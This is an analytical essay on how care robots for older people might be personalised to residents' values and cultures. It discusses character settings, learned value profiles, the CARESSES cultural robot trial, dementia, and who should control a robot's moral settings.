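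The labels can also mislead. The robot with high autonomy and very low risk keeps reminding the resident to take a painkiller, because it rates recording a missed dose as too risky. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that this is not ideal but call it predictable. A manager who picked this character for a resident who wanted to be left alone would be giving her the most persistent robot of the four.

Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The average of the 48 ratings was 4.1. The only rating below 3 was a 2, which one ethicist gave the moderate robot for repeatedly reminding the resident about a painkiller. But the ethicists took the robot's character into account, so they were partly judging whether it had behaved in character. When the resident had missed no earlier painkillers, for example, they gave similar ratings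 to the robot that recorded the dose and the one that reported it. The ratings therefore don't show which robot a particular resident should have.

Some residents have wishes that no setting can satisfy. A woman with advanced cancer might want the nurse to know at once if she misses a painkiller, but regard her blood-pressure tablets as her own business. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that their robot cannot do both, because a wellbeing setting high enough to make it report a missed painkiller promptly would also make it report a missed blood-pressure tablet. They suggest that a different way of representing character could solve this.

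People can also tune the robot by adding or changing expert cases. This is more precise, and staff can check the software's log to see which cases influenced each decision. But, as with MedEthEx, a new case also affects what the robot does in similar situations.

### Learning one resident's values

Ramanayake and Nallur leave open who should choose the settings. Misselhorn proposes a care system for the home that learns these settings from the person it looks after. She objects that the Andersons' approach treats experts as entitled to make moral decisions for others, and that adding public opinion would only combine the experts' paternalism with the majority's. She argues that reasonable people can disagree about ethics, so those who need care have a right to make their own moral decisions, especially when the outcome mainly affects them.

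The designers would begin with a list of values drawn from the capabilities approach, and interview older people to find out what those values mean to them in care. The system would then present each user with scenarios in which values conflict, asking, for example, how soon it should intervene if she has not moved for a while, or whether it should monitor her health all the time and send the results to a hospital. It would use her answers to infer a *value profile*, a ranking of what matters to her, and use that profile to decide what to do in new situations. A user who ranked privacy very highly might keep the system off the internet.

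After this training, the system would keep refining the profile based on the user's judgments of its decisions, and the user could override it at any time. It would also check whether it was working properly and switch itself off if it became unsafe. Misselhorn calls such a system a *moral avatar*, an extension of the user's moral character.

Answering scenarios is tiresome, so a robot could instead try to infer the same profile by watching what its user does. Misselhorn prefers the scenarios because watching might violate the privacy that the user values. Behaviour can also have several explanations. A resident who ignores three reminders may not want the tablets, but she may also be deaf, busy or confused, and the robot would record the same behaviour in each case.

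The right to override the system protects the user when she can still cancel an action, such as a reminder, but not after her son has read a message it sent. Before any irreversible action, the system would have to tell her what it was about to do and give her time to object, and that delay would be dangerous in an emergency. Misselhorn presents a design but reports no trial, so it is unknown how well answers to a few scenarios would predict what someone wants months later.

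Other robots could start with a profile and adapt it. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes profiles that users state when they register, profiles based on standard defaults, and profiles the robot learns from feedback. One imaginary user, Bob, gives a rank of 5 to helping anyone with a small child and 4 to helping an older person. The robot weighs these preferences, but none of them can veto a task. This suits a robot deciding whom to serve first. But if the robot treated a resident's request for silence the same way, something else could outweigh it, and she might have thought she was promised silence.

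A robot can also adapt how it persuades people. Zhong and Schmiedel want care robots to learn, over repeated meetings, which ways of motivating a resident suit her. They also warn designers to prevent residents from becoming emotionally attached to a robot that is always available. Adapting to a resident does not necessarily serve her values. It could help her if she wants to take her tablets but keeps putting it off, but if she has decided against them, the robot would learn which arguments she is worst at resisting.

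### Weighing her values against a care plan

A doctor's care plan may conflict with the priorities of a care robot's user. In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues hold that the robot should base its decisions on the user's values but also keep her safe and healthy by following the plan. As an example of software for this purpose, they cite a simulated meal-ordering robot from *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017).

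The meal robot considers four things: what the user wants, the user's health, money and the environment. Each has a target and a current level, which drops over time if nothing is done to raise it. The robot chooses the meal that minimises

Σ *sᵥ* × max(*Tᵥ* − *Sᵥ*, 0)²

Here *Tᵥ* is the target for value *v*, *Sᵥ* is the level after the meal, and *sᵥ* is how relevant the value is to the decision. Squaring makes large shortfalls count for much more than small ones, and a value above its target adds nothing. The table shows how each meal changes the four levels.

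| Meal | Desire | Health | Money | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that the frozen meal ranks first if all four values are equally important. The multinational's pizza ranks first if money matters somewhat more and the environment doesn't matter at all, and toast ranks first if money overrides everything else.

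In another example, all the targets are 100 and the levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for money and 20 for the environment. Cranefield and colleagues report that the robot orders the local pizza. But under their own formula, the local pizza leaves a total of 9,521 and the frozen meal only 6,554, so the robot should choose the frozen meal, and the published example must contain a mistake somewhere. Anyone can find it because the numbers are public, but a resident who received the pizza would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

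If a medication robot worked this way, each missed dose would lower the level for health and make the robot press the resident harder, even if the resident's views had not changed. The formula also puts health on the same scale as money and convenience, so someone has to decide how much convenience is worth a higher risk of stroke, which a care plan does not specify.

Dignum and colleagues ask whether a user's health should take priority over her free will, but leave the question open. They give the example of a customer who may decide whether to order a pizza but not what it costs. Similarly, a resident could choose when and how her robot reminds her to take her medication, but the settings wouldn't let her change the prescribed dose. She can still refuse the tablet or ask the doctor to change the prescription.

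### A cultural starting guess

The most developed attempt to adapt a care robot to culture is CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that used Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. Its central idea is to use someone's national culture as a hint about their preferences while allowing for differences between individuals (*The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, 2017).

Specialists in *transcultural nursing*, which deals with care for people of different cultures, wrote guidelines for English, Indian and Japanese users. Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care*, explain how the robot stores them. Its knowledge base is an *ontology*, a map of concepts and the relations between them, and holds three kinds of information:

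- General concepts, such as greetings, films and festivals, are the same for all users.
- Cultural entries give the likelihood that something holds for a member of a group, such as an Indian user's liking for Bollywood films.
- Personal entries record what the robot learns about its own user.

The robot makes a suggestion based on the cultural entry, observes the response and revises its estimate. If an Indian woman says that she doesn't care for films, the robot becomes less likely to mention them. It can also apply what it learns to related subjects, using a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probabilities in which evidence about one thing changes the estimates for others. *Designing an Experimental and a Reference Robot* (Recchiuto, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user who says he is Hindu. The robot then thinks it more likely that his home has a room for prayer,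 but asks him before relying on this. It always gives what a user says about himself priority over its guess about his group.

For the trial, the team also needed a comparison robot with the same functions but no knowledge of the user's culture. Recchiuto and colleagues explain that designing one was difficult because a supposedly neutral robot could easily reflect its engineers' culture. So they had the comparison robot choose at random among the habits of all three cultures until it learned the user's preferences.

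In one example, a comparison robot and a culturally competent robot each meet Mrs Smith, an imaginary English woman. The comparison robot makes the Indian *namaste* gesture, calls her "auntie", comes too close and talks too loudly. Later it asks whether she likes Japanese food. The culturally competent robot waves from a suitable distance, suggests a classic British comedy and offers to show her how to cook an English breakfast.

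The second robot is better company for Mrs Smith, but it tells her that older English people usually prefer surnames before it asks what to call her. Asking stops the robot from acting on a stereotype, but she still has to hear the stereotype. A robot that only asked what to call her would have avoided both problems.

### The care-home trial

Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, tested both robots in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Staff nominated 134 residents. After screening, refusals and withdrawals, 33 completed the trial: 15 who identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. *The CARESSES study protocol* had called for 45, with 15 from each culture.

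The researchers randomly assigned residents to the culturally competent robot, the comparison robot or their usual care. Residents with a robot could use it for up to 18 hours over two weeks, to talk, listen to music, watch videos, play games or call their families. They did not know which version they had. The main positive result was for emotional wellbeing, scored from 0 to 100:

| Group | Residents | Before | After |
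|---|---|---|---|
| Culturally competent robot | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Comparison robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The difference between the culturally competent robot and usual care was statistically significant, as was the difference between both robots combined and usual care. Changes in loneliness and physical health were not significant. The culturally competent robot did better than the comparison robot on some measures of mental health, but these differences were also not significant.

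The trial therefore offers some weak evidence that having a robot is good for residents' wellbeing, but no evidence that cultural knowledge helps. Much of the difference came from a 15-point fall among ten people without a robot, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been disappointed to miss out. The researchers also tested 12 outcomes for each comparison. If the robots had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the 12 would still appear significant about 46% of the time. The outcomes overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but a single positive result is not surprising.

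Residents also rated their robot's cultural competence on a scale up to 28. After two weeks, the culturally competent robot averaged 22.4 and the comparison robot 21.3. Both had started adapting to their users in the second week, so the comparison robot ended up with nearly the same rating despite starting with random guesses. This fits Recchiuto and colleagues' expectation that the two robots would behave increasingly alike as they learned about their users. A more useful comparison would be with a robot that greeted everyone politely and asked what they liked.

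### Manners and moral choices

Nearly everything CARESSES adapted to culture was a matter of manners: greetings, distance, volume, forms of address, topics of conversation and suggested entertainment. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) describes the aim as changing how the robot acts and speaks when it offers a service. Deciding whether to offer the service at all, or whether to tell someone else about the result, is a different kind of problem.

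A few of the guidelines come closer to moral questions, such as which rooms are off limits and what a user is likely to consider private. Here the project relied less on cultural guesses. The robot asks permission before entering a bedroom, whatever the user's culture, and the user makes the final decision about what it does for her. In the trial, it could contact relatives if the resident wished. Battistuzzi and Sgorbissa (2018), in *Embedding ethics in the design of culturally competent socially assistive robots*, explain that the team used its scenarios to find ethical problems while still designing the robot.

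The trial left out medication reminders because of ethical concerns, so it provides no evidence about the medication dilemma, but the technology has since moved closer to it. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) reports that the software now runs as an online service that can be used by devices including a pill dispenser called Pillo. Using a cultural profile to choose whether the dispenser talks about cricket or football raises few moral problems, but using the same profile to decide which users' sons to tell about a missed tablet would raise more.

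Guessing and correcting works well for manners because mistakes are small and quickly noticed. If the robot calls Mrs Smith "auntie", she can tell it to stop. But if it guesses that an Indian woman wants her son to know about her tablets, he may read the message before she can correct the robot. Better statistics would not solve this because opinions vary so much within countries. The robot should therefore not use a cultural guess to decide who receives private information.

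*Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (2022) proposes a more flexible successor. It starts with a guess about a person's background that can cover several cultures, and revises that guess in conversation. This would suit someone who grew up in Delhi and has lived in Leeds for fifty years. But even a more accurate guess about her background would not establish what she would allow.

### A resident with dementia

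Both Misselhorn and the CARESSES team leave out many care home residents. Misselhorn's system is for people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. Papadopoulos and colleagues screened residents for cognitive ability, then excluded 12 more, mainly because of apparent memory problems. By contrast, Battistuzzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Socially Assistive Robots, Older Adults and Research Ethics*, note that most studies of such robots in elder care recruit people with some cognitive impairment.

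A robot that learns from feedback could serve such a resident badly. If she tells it to stop the reminders because she wrongly believes she has taken her tablet, it may treat this as evidence that she values being left alone. The right to override the robot protects other residents, but it could leave her without her medicine.

One solution would be to keep the profile she made while she could still weigh up the scenarios. Ronald Dworkin argued that such earlier wishes should govern a person's care once she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should give priority to her present interests, which may be quite different. For example, a woman who once insisted on privacy may now be calmer when her daughter knows everything.

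An old profile is useful evidence in either case, but a robot should not follow it automatically. The robot cannot tell whether her distress comes from the reminder, the tablet or something else. Someone who knows her should review the settings as her condition changes. Until then, the robot should keep to small, reversible steps, such as a gentler reminder.

### Relatives and shifting settings

Misselhorn suggests that a moral avatar might protect a user's autonomy better than relatives or carers, who may be tempted to impose their own moral views. But she acknowledges that most users would need help setting it up. The helper will often be a daughter or son, and if a daughter answers the scenarios on her mother's behalf, the robot will learn the daughter's values and treat them as her mother's.

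The robot can't detect this from the answers alone. A care home could reduce the risk by having someone without a stake in the result help the resident answer in private. The robot could then tell her in plain words what it had concluded, for example "If you miss a blood-pressure tablet, I will tell your daughter the next day", and ask whether that was right.

Settings can also change without anyone choosing the change. Suppose a version of Ramanayake and Nallur's robot learned from behaviour and raised its autonomy setting by 0.5 each time the resident snoozed a reminder. If the setting started at 2, three snoozes would raise it to 3.5, and the robot would stop reporting missed doses in cases where the expert, for the sake of autonomy, disapproved of reporting them. The resident might have snoozed each reminder only to finish her lunch. As the robot became quieter, she would miss more tablets,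 and it could not detect that its own silence was part of the cause.

Freezing the settings at numbers chosen on the first day would cause other problems, because people's values change and their judgements depend on context. Cranefield and colleagues rely on research that found values are relatively stable over a lifetime, while Misselhorn argues that people weigh capabilities differently at different stages of life. Both can be true, since someone may care about health as much as ever at 90 but want fewer treatments to preserve it. Londoño and colleagues found that health workers' ethical judgements of robots varied even at one time, as they often judged the same robot from several conflicting perspectives, depending on the context.

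A reasonable compromise is to let the robot adapt its manners on its own but only propose changes to its moral settings. If a resident keeps snoozing her morning reminder, it could ask whether she would prefer one after breakfast. It should not conclude from this that she no longer wants the nurse to know about missed doses. Staff could also review the settings with her every few months and after any serious illness, when her priorities are most likely to have changed.

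### Who may change what

A resident who understands the consequences should control the settings that mainly affect her, and staff should control shared limits such as night-time alerts. Relatives may know things about the resident that nobody else does, which is a reason to consult them but not to let them change the settings. The manufacturer should not be able to reset anyone's choices with a software update.

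The robot should record who made each change to its settings and when. Dignum and colleagues ask who is liable if an autonomous car hurts someone, and one candidate they list is the owner who personalised its decisions. They insist that the machine is never responsible. The same question would arise if a resident had a stroke after her son turned off the robot's alerts. Without a record, the son could blame the robot, the manufacturer could blame the care home, and nobody could show what the resident had wanted.

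Some limits should not be adjustable, such as the bans on restraining residents and on lying to them about who sees their data. To make such a ban absolute, designers have to remove the action from the robot's options before it starts weighing them. Restraint was not an option in Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, but if it had been, its autonomy score of −1 would just pass the test in a robot with an autonomy setting of 0. Adding a rule against restraint would not fully solve this, because their robot can break a rule if the expert cases support it and the character settings allow it.

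It is harder to say whether the alert for missed insulin should also be fixed, because a competent adult may refuse insulin too. The best argument for fixing it, at least at first, is that the robot cannot tell a considered refusal from confusion caused by low or high blood sugar, and the resident could die before anyone asked. A nurse who answers the alert can find out which it is. If the resident understands the danger and still refuses, the nurse and doctor can record her decision and agree with her on what the robot should do next time.
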